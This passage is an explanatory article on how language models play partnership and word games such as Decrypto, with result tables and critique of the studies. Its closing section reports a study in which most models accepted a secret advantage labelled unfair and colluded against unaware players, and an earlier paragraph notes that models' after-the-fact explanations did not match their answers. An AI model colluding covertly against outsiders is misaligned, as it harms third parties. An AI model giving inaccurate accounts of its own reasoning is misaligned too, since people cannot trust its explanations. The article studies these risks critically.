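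A program paired with a copy of itself never misunderstands a hint, and a larger *K* makes its hints harder for Eve to interpret. But a larger *K* causes confusion when the two different programs are partners. When *K* is 50, GloVe may use "oil" as a hint for "fire", but "oil" isn't among the thousand words closest to "fire" in Word2Vec. When *K* was above 128, most games with mixed partners ended in miscommunication. *Codenames as a Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a similar drop in performance for mixed pairs in a word game with no opposing team. An opponent makes the problem worse because partners can't solve it by giving obvious hints.

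The language models did as well with each other as with copies of themselves, as one would expect if they had learned similar associations from human text. The number of miscommunications depended mainly on which model played Bob, and the smallest, Llama 3.1-8B, caused the most. The models' success with each other is less impressive because Eve won the vast majority of games, and obvious hints are easy for partners to understand but also easy for opponents to intercept.

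### People and models in Decrypto

Ten human pairs played with Llama 3.1-70B playing Eve, their opponent. The researchers then replayed these games with the same human hints, but with a model making either Bob's guesses or Eve's. The table shows averages over three replays of the ten games. Two miscommunications end a game, so the worst possible total is 20 miscommunications across the ten games.

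| Player (2025 test) | Miscommunications as Bob | Team's wins with this Bob | Human pairs' wins against this Eve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human, original games | 11 | 40% | – |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 12.7 | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 17.3 | 3% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 18.7 | 7% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 18.7 | 3% | 47% |
| GloVe program | 20 | 0% | 20% |

Strong opponents weren't always good partners. DeepSeek-R1 was as hard for the human pairs to beat as Claude 3.7, but it misunderstood far more of their hints. The GloVe program was just as hard to beat but useless as a partner.

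Most of these models were clearly worse partners than the people they replaced, though the test exaggerates the gap. A human Alice could see what her partner had misunderstood and adjust her next hints, but in the replays she couldn't adjust to the model. Ten games are also too few for precise comparisons. For example, Llama 3.1-70B held the human pairs to 40% in the original games but allowed them 47% when it replayed the same role. Lupu and colleagues acknowledge that their players were not a representative sample.

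In another experiment, the researchers asked models playing Alice to predict Eve's guess. All of them except Llama 3.1-70B predicted on nearly every turn that Eve would find the code, although she found it only about 52% of the time. Lupu and colleagues conclude that the models failed to take Eve's perspective and ignored the risk that she would find the code when choosing their hints.

The predictions alone are weak evidence for this. A player who must name a single code should name the most likely one, which can be the correct code on every turn even if Eve often misses it. The models' written reasoning is stronger evidence. Several predicted an interception on the first turn, and only Llama pointed out that Eve could do no better than guess at random. Asking Alice for the probability of an interception would have been a better test.

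The researchers also asked models playing Eve to name the four keywords, then revealed the real ones and asked each model what it had thought they were. No model reproduced its own wrong answer more than 10% of the time, though the task was demanding because the model couldn't see its earlier answer. The result is still a reason to be careful with a model's explanation of a bid when it is given only afterwards.

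### Newer models

The models in these Guandan, DouDizhu and Decrypto tests date from early 2025 or earlier, so their scores don't show how well late-2026 models would play. Several 2026 projects have used newer models, but mostly in other games or roles. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models in the cooperative game Hanabi. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, from February 2026, covers chess, poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden identities. In September, Li and colleagues had a language model write a bridge-playing program rather than play the game itself.

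A live league on the company Softmax's website comes closer to testing partnership play. According to Softmax's *Trick Taking*, copies of Claude play Euchre, Spades, Hearts and Oh Hell, following instructions that entrants submit. The players can't chat, so partners communicate only through bids and cards. The server assigns new partners for every episode and never pairs an entrant with itself.

However, the ratings rank the entrants' instructions, so they are little help in judging Claude itself. The leader had 1,298 points and the runner-up 1,132, so the wording of the instructions may matter a lot. One rating covers all four games, including Hearts and Oh Hell, which people normally play without partners. The league also doesn't test whether different models can interpret each other's play, since every entrant's instructions go to Claude. Softmax doesn't name the version of Claude or date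 the ratings.

### When coordination harms outsiders

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, studied collusion between language models in a four-player bluffing card game without teams. Players put cards face down and claim what they are, and the next player may challenge the claim. The researchers offered models a secret advantage that they could share with one other player, such as a private channel. They told the models that it was unfair to the other players and that they could refuse it.

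Ten of the twelve models accepted an advantage that the offer called unfair at least 98% of the time. The other two refused, but often accepted the same advantage when the offer didn't call it unfair. In games between smaller models, the secret partners challenged other players' claims less often and scored more, and the gap between them and the outsiders grew. This part of the study doesn't show how larger models would use such an advantage.

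Zeng and Rudzicz cite *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation, on the danger that some agents will coordinate at the expense of others. The secret partners cooperated successfully if we count only their own scores, but Dafoe and colleagues define cooperation as improving everyone's welfare, so under their definition the outsiders' losses also count. The same applies to sellers whose pricing programs learn to keep prices high together, because their customers pay more.

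This can't be distinguished from good bridge by payoffs alone, because North and South also gain at the expense of East and West. But East and West agreed to play against a partnership and may ask what its bids mean. In the bluffing game, the outsiders don't know they are facing a team, so they can't ask about its agreements or form a partnership in response.
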